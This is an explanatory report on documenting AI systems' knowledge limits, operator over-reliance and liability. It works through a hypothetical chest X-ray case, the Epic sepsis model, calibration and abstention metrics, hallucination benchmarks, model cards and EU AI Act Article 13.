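# Documenting the Limits of AI Systems, Over-Reliance by Operators, and Liability for Misused Outputs

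## How undocumented limits lead to wrong decisions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that reads X-rays, ranks job applicants or drafts legal text works well for some inputs and tasks and poorly for others. Its knowledge limits are the boundaries of the inputs, conditions and tasks beyond which its output is not known to be reliable. Engineers find some of these limits by testing, but others go untested, or the test results never reach the person who reads the output. When that person acts on a wrong answer, people ask whether anyone could have known about the limit, who should have passed that knowledge on, and who pays for the harm. Researchers in computer science, human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and liability law study these questions, but they sometimes use the same words in different senses.

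In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The manufacturer tested it only on adults standing upright in an X-ray room. A technician uses a portable machine to X-ray a breathless patient who cannot stand and is lying flat in bed. Air from a collapsed lung rises to the top of the chest when a patient stands, but when a patient lies flat it gathers at the front and base, where it is harder to see. The software marks the image "no collapsed lung, 97% confidence". A junior doctor accepts the result and moves on, but the lung has collapsed, and the patient suffers lasting damage before anyone notices.

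The company is the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The doctor is the operator, who reads the output and acts on it. These roles can overlap. A hospital that builds its own AI system is both provider and deployer, and a doctor in solo practice who buys one is both deployer and operator. The terms are not always used this way. In the EU's AI Act, for example, "operator" covers every business in the supply chain. The division of duties also varies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the term that a presidential order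 of September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of AI (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

### Four causes of the same mistake

At least four explanations for the doctor's mistake fit the story as told, and changing one fact at a time distinguishes them.

Perhaps the provider never documented the limit. It had no results for patients lying down, and its instructions for use (the information a provider gives a deployer on how to use a system and where it fails) did not mention the gap, so even a careful doctor could not have found it there. Someone at the company may have known about the gap and not written it down, in which case an afternoon's editing would have fixed the problem. It would be worse if nobody had thought about bedside images at all, because then only new testing would have revealed the limit.

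Now suppose the instructions did state the limit and the doctor had read them. In this case, misplaced trust caused the wrong decision. For months the doctor had seen the software agree with senior radiologists on ordinary images, and so trusted it on a different kind of image too.

The limit may instead have been on page 41 of a manual on the hospital's intranet, while the screen showed the same green box and percentage for a bedside image as for any other. That interface was poor because it didn't show the limit when the user had to make a decision.

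Finally, suppose the screen did display a warning that there were no test results for patients lying down. The doctor believed it, set the software's answer aside and examined the image unaided, but missed the collapse because they did not know where the air gathers. Better documentation would not have supplied the skill this doctor lacked. Operators may also lack skill in working with AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, argue that employers need to know how well a person works with an AI assistant, and that existing credentials do not show it. They have an interest in this claim because they are designing a test of that ability, but the distinction between professional skill and skill with AI is easy to accept. A radiologist with twenty years' experience may never have had to judge whether software was operating outside its limits.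 Peh and colleagues also point out that knowing language models invent things is different from catching an invention under time pressure.

The distinction matters because each cause has its own remedy, and different parties often control those remedies. Only the provider can easily supply a missing test result, while the deployer decides who works the night shift and what training they get. Incidents will often have several of these causes, and fixing one may reveal another. For example, a hospital that obtains the missing sentence can still put it on page 41, where staff are unlikely to see it.

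### What NIST asks for in MAP 2.2

NIST addresses undocumented limits in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released on January 26, 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect, and the measure and manage functions build on that work. Under item MAP 2.2 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should document the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. The documentation should give "sufficient information to assist relevant AI actors when making decisions", where "AI actors" means the people and organisations involved with the system, from designers to users. On a plain reading, an accurate list of limits falls short of MAP 2.2 if it doesn't help the people who rely on the system, such as a doctor on a night shift, to make decisions.

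Two neighbouring items in the measure function lean on the same idea. In one, NIST asks organisations to document how far results generalise beyond the conditions of development. In the other it asks them to show that a system can fail safely, particularly when someone makes it operate beyond its knowledge limits. (Operator proficiency has an item of its own, MAP 3.4.)

NIST gives its reasons in the MAP 2.2 entry of *Map*, part of the framework's companion playbook of suggested actions. Different groups design, test, sell, install and use a system, and they often cannot see or control one another's work. Designers' early choices change how the system behaves, and the setting in which a deployer installs it changes how that behaviour affects people. Good work at one stage can therefore be undermined at another. Decisions can go wrong when the system is used, for example because end users trust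 it too much or too little. According to NIST, documenting the system's knowledge limits can reduce the uncertainty.

The playbook states the last step of that argument only briefly, but the reasoning is probably as follows. An operator who never saw the tests has to judge the system on something else, such as its reputation, the sales presentation or last week's results. If the operator doesn't know the system's limits, good results within them lead to too much trust outside them. Operators also trust too little. One absurd answer on a bedside image may persuade a doctor that the software is worthless, even for the upright images on which it does well. With a written limit, the operator would know where not to trust the system, and the doctor would have an explanation for the bad answer and could keep trusting the software on upright images.

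NIST suggests that organisations document the settings and conditions outside the intended use (the task, users and setting for which the provider says the system is fit), and any other data and AI systems their system depends on. It also suggests testing people and the system together in conditions close to real use, and checking whether end users correctly understand the output. In the hospital, documenting the excluded conditions might have produced the missing sentence, and a trial with junior doctors at night might have exposed the problem with the green box. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't define how much information is "sufficient".

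NIST's status page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.0 as under revision, and NIST will update the playbook once the framework is done. No revised text had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording of MAP 2.2 still stands. Separately, NIST released draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation in July 2026 and took comments until mid-September.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

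Concern about operators who trust machines too much or too little is much older than current AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads operators to monitor badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Abuse* is when designers automate a function, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance.

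False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how often the condition occurs. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 images show a collapsed lung, and the software flags all 10 but also flags 5% of the healthy images. That makes about 500 false alarms and 10 true ones, so about 2% of alarms are correct. A doctor who starts to ignore the alarms is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually ignore a true one.

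Abuse is the easiest category to overlook after an accident, because the operator visibly made the mistake. If the hospital had stopped employing a night radiologist because it had the software, the junior doctor's job would have become whatever tasks the software did not do. Parasuraman and Riley say that such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

In this literature, a person who misuses an AI system is usually trying to do the job properly, though in everyday talk about AI "misuse" often means fraud or hacking. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of the field, restates misuse as a failure in which people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. That definition fits knowledge limits well. A critical assumption of the X-ray software was that patients were upright, and if nobody wrote that down, the doctor could only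 have violated it inadvertently.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust, roughly, as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, information and experience produce beliefs about the automation, those beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Often they do not, because an operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A survey showing that doctors trust the software is therefore weak evidence of how they use it in practice.

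For Lee and See the aim is trust that matches what the automation can really do. More trust is no improvement in itself. Where trust exceeds capability they speak of overtrust, and where it falls short, of distrust. They call the match calibration. (Engineers also use that word for a property of the system, the match between the confidence it states and how often it is right. If the software were right on only 70% of the bedside images that it marks "97%", it would be badly calibrated in this second sense.)

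A person's trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be too high for some inputs. Lee and See use "specificity" to describe how far trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system instead of to the whole, and the same idea applies to kinds of input. Suppose the software is right on 98% of upright images and 70% of bedside ones, and one image in twenty comes from a bedside. Its overall accuracy is then 96.6%. A doctor who expects it to be right about 97% of the time is close to the true average but trusts it far too much for patients who are too ill to stand. The doctor lacks the accuracy figures for each type of image.

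Reliance, unlike trust, shows up case by case. An output is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The operator rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Raees and Papangelis add a complication to these usual definitions. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well but is only complying. In their view, appropriate reliance requires the person to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure that. The table also doesn't account for luck. If the software had happened to be right about the bedside patient, the doctor would not have over-relied on it in that case, but would still have used it where nobody knew whether it worked.

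Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own checking or over contrary evidence, and it is a possible cause of over-reliance. Some writers don't distinguish the two. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, for instance, treats inappropriate reliance as a form of automation bias, in which users defer to the system despite available contradictory evidence. Distinguishing them is more useful for assigning blame. If the doctor's patient was breathless and had faint sounds on one side of the chest, and the doctor trusted the software over both signs, automation bias is a fair description. If there was no contrary evidence and no document mentioned bedside images, the doctor over-relied on the software without any obvious bias.

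### Negligence, product liability and contract

After the harm, the patient or the hospital may seek compensation through three main legal routes. The details vary by country and, in the United States, by state. A written limit can matter in each route, for different reasons.

To prove negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person in the same position would have done, and caused the damage by that failure. The patient could bring such a claim against the company, the hospital and the doctor together, and a court would judge each by the standard of its own role. Documents serve mainly as evidence of what each party knew or should have known, so a clear limit in the instructions helps the company and hurts a doctor who ignored it. Voluntary guidance may also serve as evidence of what careful organisations do. The law firm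 Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that another NIST text, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, could become a de facto benchmark by which regulators and plaintiffs judge diligence. The firm was writing only about cybersecurity, but a claimant's lawyer could try the same argument with MAP 2.2.

In product liability, the claimant must generally show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defendant is usually the manufacturer, here the provider, although sellers can also be liable. Under strict product liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness. US law commonly distinguishes manufacturing defects (a particular copy was made wrong), design defects (every copy has the flaw) and failures to warn (the maker did not adequately disclose the product's risks). For design and warning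 claims, many US courts in practice ask what would have been reasonable, which makes these claims similar to negligence. An undocumented limit seems to fit a failure-to-warn claim, but the patient would generally also have to show that a warning would have changed the outcome, and the provider could respond that the doctor never opened the manual. Legal systems also differ on whether software is a "product".

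In a contract claim, the hospital would argue that the software did not do what the purchase agreement said it would. The hospital generally need not show that the company was careless. A written limit narrows what the company promised, so if the agreement covers only upright adults, a failure at the bedside does not breach it. Such agreements often cap damages, exclude some kinds of loss, or include an indemnity, which is one side's promise to reimburse the other for claims brought by outsiders. The patient is normally not a party to the agreement and cannot sue under it. The agreement may still determine who bears the final cost, because a hospital that has paid the patient may be able to recover the money from the company, or may find that it signed away that right.

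## Testing where a system stops being reliable

All three kinds of claim depend partly on which limits the provider knew about or could have found. The methods for finding these limits are fairly ordinary, though they require more data, time and cooperation than a single accuracy test.

Testers first define the task and the operating domain, meaning the conditions the system was designed for. The task description needs to be specific enough for a tester to decide which images belong in the test, such as "finds collapsed lungs on frontal chest X-rays of adults, so that an emergency department can treat patients sooner" rather than "reads chest X-rays." NIST also suggests reviewing "off-label" uses, a term borrowed from medicine that here means uses outside the system's intended purpose.

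The next step is to list the conditions likely to vary. For chest X-rays, these include the patient's position, age and build, the make of the machine, the size of the collapse, and any tubes or wires lying across the chest. The technicians who take the images will probably think of conditions that the engineers would not. The provider then tests each condition separately, with enough cases to give a usable figure, and the deployer repeats the tests at its own site. Finally, somebody records which of the listed conditions went untested. Without that record, a reader can easily assume that the software works on children's X-rays when nobody has checked.

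### What an average of 94% hides

Suppose the company in the hospital example runs such a test. It collects 1,000 images on which radiologists have confirmed a collapsed lung and counts how many the software finds.

| Type of image | Collapsed lungs | Found by the software | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, in the X-ray room | 900 | 864 | 96% |
| Portable, at the bedside | 100 | 76 | 76% |
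| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The software misses 24% of collapses on bedside images and 4% on standing images, so its overall detection rate depends on the mix of patients. A brochure could truthfully advertise that it finds 94% of collapses, but the same software would find 86% in a hospital where half the collapses appear on bedside images, and 76% in an intensive care unit that takes only bedside images.

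The 76% is rather uncertain because it comes from a sample of 100. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 83%, using Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples than the usual textbook formula. Roughly, any true detection rate in that range is reasonably consistent with finding 76 out of 100. The interval for standing images is much narrower, about 94.5% to 97.1%, and it is far enough from the bedside interval that chance is a poor explanation for the difference. To estimate the bedside rate to within about four percentage points either way, the company would need around 440 bedside images with a collapse.

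Small samples are more dangerous when the result is good, because the company might be tempted to call the software reliable for children. Software that misses 14% of collapses in children would still find every collapse in a test of 20 such images about one time in 20.

Testing conditions one at a time can also miss failures that occur only when conditions are combined. The software might work on bedside images and on images of obese patients but fail on bedside images of obese patients. Two patient positions, three age groups and four makes of machine give 24 combinations, and few test sets have enough collapsed lungs to test them all. A company that checks dozens of small groups will also see some poor results by chance. It makes sense to test the combinations that clinicians consider risky, and to retest any surprising result on new images.

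All these figures measure sensitivity, the share of real collapses the software finds. Software that flagged every image would score 100%, so the company also needs a matching test on images without a collapse, again split by condition, to count false alarms.

### The Epic sepsis model

A provider can test a system carefully at its own sites and still know little about how it will perform at other hospitals. The best-known example is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own studies at three sites found an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability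 that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the Epic sepsis model on hospital inpatients. At a standard alert threshold, the model detected 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two county emergency departments, cites those figures as a reason to check the model in other hospitals and settings.

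Results at other hospitals varied widely. The meta-analysis pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, but chance could explain almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that results in separate external tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital therefore can't tell from the pooled average whether its model performs as well as Epic reported or slightly worse than a coin toss.

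The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may have been part of the problem, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may add little.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. The 2026 study tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had done so. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. Performance still differed considerably between hospitals. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of flagged patients at the University of Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. That threshold was a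 score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed far more patients, or raised far more alarms, than it intended.

Test results also depend on how testers count. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores instead of patients, and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. Nurses who answer every alert will see a rate closer to that, unless the hospital silences repeats.

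Their study also left one condition untested. On Epic's advice, the hospitals discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then, who made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The good AUROC does not cover these patients, although some of the sickest may be among them.

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the model locally. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

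### Checking the stated confidence

Results for each condition help a doctor judge a class of images. The percentage on the screen is meant to help them judge the particular image they are looking at, so it needs a separate test.

If the X-ray software is well calibrated, about 180 of every 200 outputs it marks "90% confidence" are right. If only 150 are right, its accuracy on those outputs is 75%, and it overstates its reliability by 15 percentage points.

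To combine such gaps into one number, testers sort all the outputs into bins by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of outputs, $B$ is the number of bins, and $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$. $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of outputs in bin $b$ that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the average stated confidence of all outputs in that bin. An error of zero means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

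Like the 94%, this number is an average. Suppose the software also produced 800 outputs marked 70%, and 560 of them were right, so this bin has no gap. The expected calibration error is then 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.03. The average is only three points even though there is a 15-point gap in the outputs marked 90%, which a busy doctor is least likely to check.

Gaps between confidence and accuracy can also cancel out within a bin. For example, software might assign 80% confidence to its outputs on 50 standing images and 50 bedside images, and get 48 of the standing images and 32 of the bedside images right. That makes 80 right out of 100, so the bin adds nothing to the error, although the software is underconfident by 16 percentage points on standing images and overconfident by 16 on bedside images. Testers can catch this by calculating the error separately for each condition.

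A well-calibrated system can still be useless. If one image in ten shows a collapse and the software marks every image "10% chance of collapse", it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help doctors decide whom to treat. Engineers can often fix poor calibration without retraining the system by using fresh data to rescale the percentages, but the fix may not hold for a different mix of patients.

### Withholding the least certain answers

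A system can also abstain, which means withholding an answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Its engineers rank the answers by confidence and withhold the bottom 200. If those 200 contain 60 of the errors, 40 errors remain among 800 answers, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

Withholding 200 answers lowers coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, from 100% to 80%, and 140 of those answers were right. Withholding more answers usually reduces the error rate by less. If the next 200 answers contain 16 errors, withholding them as well lowers the error rate to 4% and coverage to 60%.

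The improvement depends entirely on how well the confidence scores rank the answers. Withholding 200 answers at random would have removed about 20 errors and left the error rate at 10%. Calibration matters less here, because a system whose percentages are all 15 points too high can still rank its answers correctly.

A provider that advertises a 5% error rate should also publish the share of cases the software answers, here 80%. The deployer has to plan for the other 20%, which go to a person and tend to be the hard ones. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 40 errors on the 800 it answers. If radiologists get 40 of the other 200 wrong, the hospital's overall error rate is 8%. The hospital should also check which patients the withheld cases come from. If nearly all the withheld images are taken at the bedside, the software has in practice stopped working for the sickest patients, and the hospital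 needs enough radiologists to read their images.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Ranking by confidence fails when a system is confidently wrong, as in the hospital example, where the software reported 97% confidence on an image unlike any in its tests. Engineers therefore add out-of-distribution detection, which checks separately for unfamiliar inputs. One common method converts each image into a list of numbers that summarise its features, measures how far that list is from those of the training images, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

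Such a detector would easily catch a photograph of a knee. A bedside chest X-ray is harder to catch because it shows the same ribs, heart and lungs as a standing one, and may fall well within the distance the detector treats as normal. The features that distinguish it from a standing image may also have little to do with what makes a collapse hard to see. Some changes don't show up in the images. If a hospital starts treating smaller collapses than it used to, its images look the same as before, but the right answer for some of them has changed.

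The threshold also involves a trade-off. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. Staff see 65 flags, of which 16 are correct, and four unfamiliar images are missed. Lowering the threshold would catch more unfamiliar images but cause more false alarms.

A simple rule often works better for a known limit. For example, an X-ray's file may record whether the machine was portable, and if that entry is reliable, the software can refuse images from portable machines. But nobody can write a rule for a condition they have not thought of, so a provider has reason to use both methods.

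### Language models that guess

The procedure above requires a list of tasks. Nobody can write a complete one for a general-purpose language model, because its users may ask about anything. Testers can still sample questions from many fields and check whether the model declines the ones it can't answer correctly.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions, each with one short correct answer, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model being tested gets no documents or search tool, and is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

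The headline figure is the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows, with $i$ for incorrect answers, $p$ for partially correct ones and $a$ for questions the model did not attempt:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right at maximum effort, it answered 59% incorrectly and gave a partial answer or declined on the rest. Because this rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly, it does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false.

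The difference is large in practice. The table uses data from the benchmark's page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and effort setting | Correct answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
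| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most right answers but still guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't have the answer to. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gives about 21 more right answers per 100 questions and about seven more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice, at least on questions like these, if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The benchmark's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which weights the harm and the good equally and may not suit settings such as a pharmacy, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

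A low rate can also come from a model that knows very little and declines often. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate also varies with settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a deployer that changes the setting needs to test again.

OpenAI's models have improved on this measure, though not steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy or were public, and the current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once. On the revised test, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59%. This increase does not necessarily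 mean that the newer model gave more wrong answers. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 has a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 25 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 62.5%.

The test covers short factual questions answered from memory, so a product that searches the web or reads a client's documents may do much better or fail in other ways. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models may not hold for other question sets. They also found that different models led in different fields, so a law firm would do better to look at the results for law or write its own test.

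Research from 2025 and 2026, mostly on older or smaller models, suggests that training or instructing models to decline more often reduces hallucinations, but also reduces coverage, as withholding X-ray results does. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the benchmark's questions. In a 50-question trial, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that a plain instruction to abstain eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but that both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

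Models also seem to have trouble using what they know. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist. When asked what such a concept means, the models made something up 33.4% of the time, but when asked whether it exists, they were wrong only 16.2% of the time. The models that declined most often to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

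*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) tries to get around this with a method that looks for conflicts in what a model has learned about a question before the model answers. Most of the remaining failures involved spurious facts, as one would expect, since the method has no conflict to find when a model has learned the same falsehood from every source. The tests also included questions with a false premise and questions too vague to answer, neither of which AA-Omniscience is designed to cover. A law firm writing its own test could include both kinds, along with ordinary questions from its files, and count wrong answers and needless refusals separately.

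## Writing the limits down

In the hospital example, the company now knows that its software misses about a quarter of collapsed lungs on bedside images. So far that figure is only in an internal test report. Before it can help the doctor, it has to pass through several documents that different people write for different readers, and any of those writers may leave it out.

### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and instructions for use

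A datasheet records how a dataset's creators assembled it and what they meant it for. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, based on the sheets that come with electronic components. An engineer reading the datasheet for the X-ray software's training data might find that nearly all the images came from standing adults, and suspect that the software has trouble with bedside images. The engineer could not measure the problem from the datasheet, though, because a datasheet does not fully describe how any model performs, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out.

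A model card describes one trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that could change the model's performance, such as the people in the data, the camera or the lighting. The card should list the factors likely to matter and those with test results, and explain any difference between the two lists.

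That comparison is the most useful part of the format for finding knowledge limits. In their sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues list camera type, lighting and humidity as possibly relevant, but give results only by age and gender because the public test set had no labels for the other factors. A reader can see that nobody has measured how well the detector works in dim light. The X-ray company could have done the same for the patient's position.

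A system card covers a model together with the tools and safeguards around it. AI companies also use the name for the safety reports they publish with new models, which are now much longer than the original one or two pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turned the cards of 28 models into trading cards, labels GPT-6 Astra "28k words", apparently the length of its card. Much of the material in these reports concerns catastrophic risks, autonomy and malicious use, so a law firm may find little about how often the model misreads a lease.

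The deployer receives the instructions for use along with the finished product. They can leave out most of how the provider built the model, but the hospital needs them to cover which images the software can handle and what staff should do with the rest.

| Document | What it describes | Main readers | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's origin, contents and intended use | Engineers who train or test models | How well a model performs |
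| Model card | One model's intended use, test results and limitations | Developers choosing a model | How a product built on the model performs |
| System card | A model with its tools and safeguards | Developers, safety researchers and regulators | Results for a particular deployer's task |
| Instructions for use | A finished product and where it fails | Deployers | Results at the deployer's own site |

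Even when test results are complete, someone must still decide whether they are good enough. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that brings together published evaluations of language models, does not judge whether a score is adequate for deployment, because that depends on the jurisdiction and the use. Software that finds 76% of collapsed lungs might be acceptable if it only moves urgent images up a radiologist's queue, but would be unacceptable if patients were sent home on a "no collapsed lung" result.

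### Products built on someone else's model

Suppose the X-ray company also sells a tool that drafts reports with another firm's general-purpose language model. The company writes the model's standing instructions, connects it to patient records, and adds a search function and a screen. Each addition affects the drafts. If the model summarises the right record correctly 98% of the time, but the search finds the right record only 90% of the time, about 88% of drafts will be correct (0.98 × 0.90), assuming that a draft based on the wrong record is always wrong. The model's card could still correctly list 98%. A product can also be more accurate than its model, for example if the company adds a check that catches wrong dates.

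The model's provider cannot solve this by writing a longer card, because it did not build the search function and may not know the drafting tool exists. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with HubSpot Breeze, a service that lets businesses build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement). HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

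Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In all four cases, the same company makes the model and the agent. None of the companies that build on someone else's model had published a system card for their agent, although a separate document matters most in their case.

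### A limit statement for the X-ray software

A test result becomes useful to an operator when it comes with the condition it applies to, the size of the failure, the evidence, the consequence and the action required. For bedside images, the instructions might read:

> On bedside images from portable machines, a "no collapsed lung" result does not rule out a collapsed lung. In the manufacturer's test of version 2.1 in March 2026, the software missed 24 of 100 collapsed lungs on bedside images of adults, compared with 36 of 900 on standing images. The true miss rate at the bedside is probably between 17% and 33%. A doctor trained to read bedside images must check every one, whatever the software shows. The manufacturer has not tested images of children.

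Many manuals would instead have something like "Performance may vary with image quality and patient characteristics." This is true of every X-ray tool and every radiologist. It gives the doctor no reason to treat a bedside image differently from a standing one, and no test result could prove it wrong. It has some advantages for the company, since it is short, never goes out of date, and covers problems nobody has found yet.

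The specific statement is much better, but it has weaknesses. A reader may assume that any condition it leaves out is safe, which is why it needs the sentence about children. The range of 17% to 33% accounts only for chance in testing 100 images, and the hospital's own machines could produce a worse result. The statement also requires a doctor who can read bedside images, and the hospital in the original example had none on the night shift. A hospital that reads the statement before buying the software can plan for this, but one that reads it afterwards may have to pay for another radiologist or stop using the software at the bedside.

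The doctor also can't tell from the miss rate alone how likely it is that a particular "no collapsed lung" result is wrong, because that depends on how common collapsed lungs are among the patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bedside images show a collapse, and the software correctly clears 95% of the other 900. It correctly clears 855 patients and misses 24 collapses, so 24 of its 879 negative results are wrong, or 2.7%. If doctors order the X-ray only when they strongly suspect a collapse, and 400 of the 1,000 images show one, the software correctly clears 570 patients and misses 96 collapses, so 14.4% of its negative results are wrong. The company can supply the miss rate and the false alarm rate, but only the hospital knows how common collapsed lungs are among its patients, so the hospital has to finish the calculation.

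Some researchers have tried to make such statements more formal. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an extension of the model card in which developers write a kind of contract, with pre-conditions that must hold before anyone uses the model and post-conditions that describe the expected results. "The image comes from a fixed machine and shows a standing adult" would work well as a pre-condition because staff can check it in seconds, whereas "The image is of adequate quality" would still leave them to decide what counts as adequate.

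### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. These systems include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. *Article 13* of the Act requires the instructions to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. The table applies the main items to the X-ray software.

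| Required content | What the X-ray company might write |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Finding possible collapsed lungs on frontal chest X-rays of adults |
| Tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | 96% found on standing images and 76% on bedside images |
| Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | A doctor may rely on a negative bedside result and leave a collapse untreated |
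| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Results by age and build, with a note that none exist for children |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | Accepted views, machines and file types |
| Human oversight measures | A trained doctor reads every bedside image |
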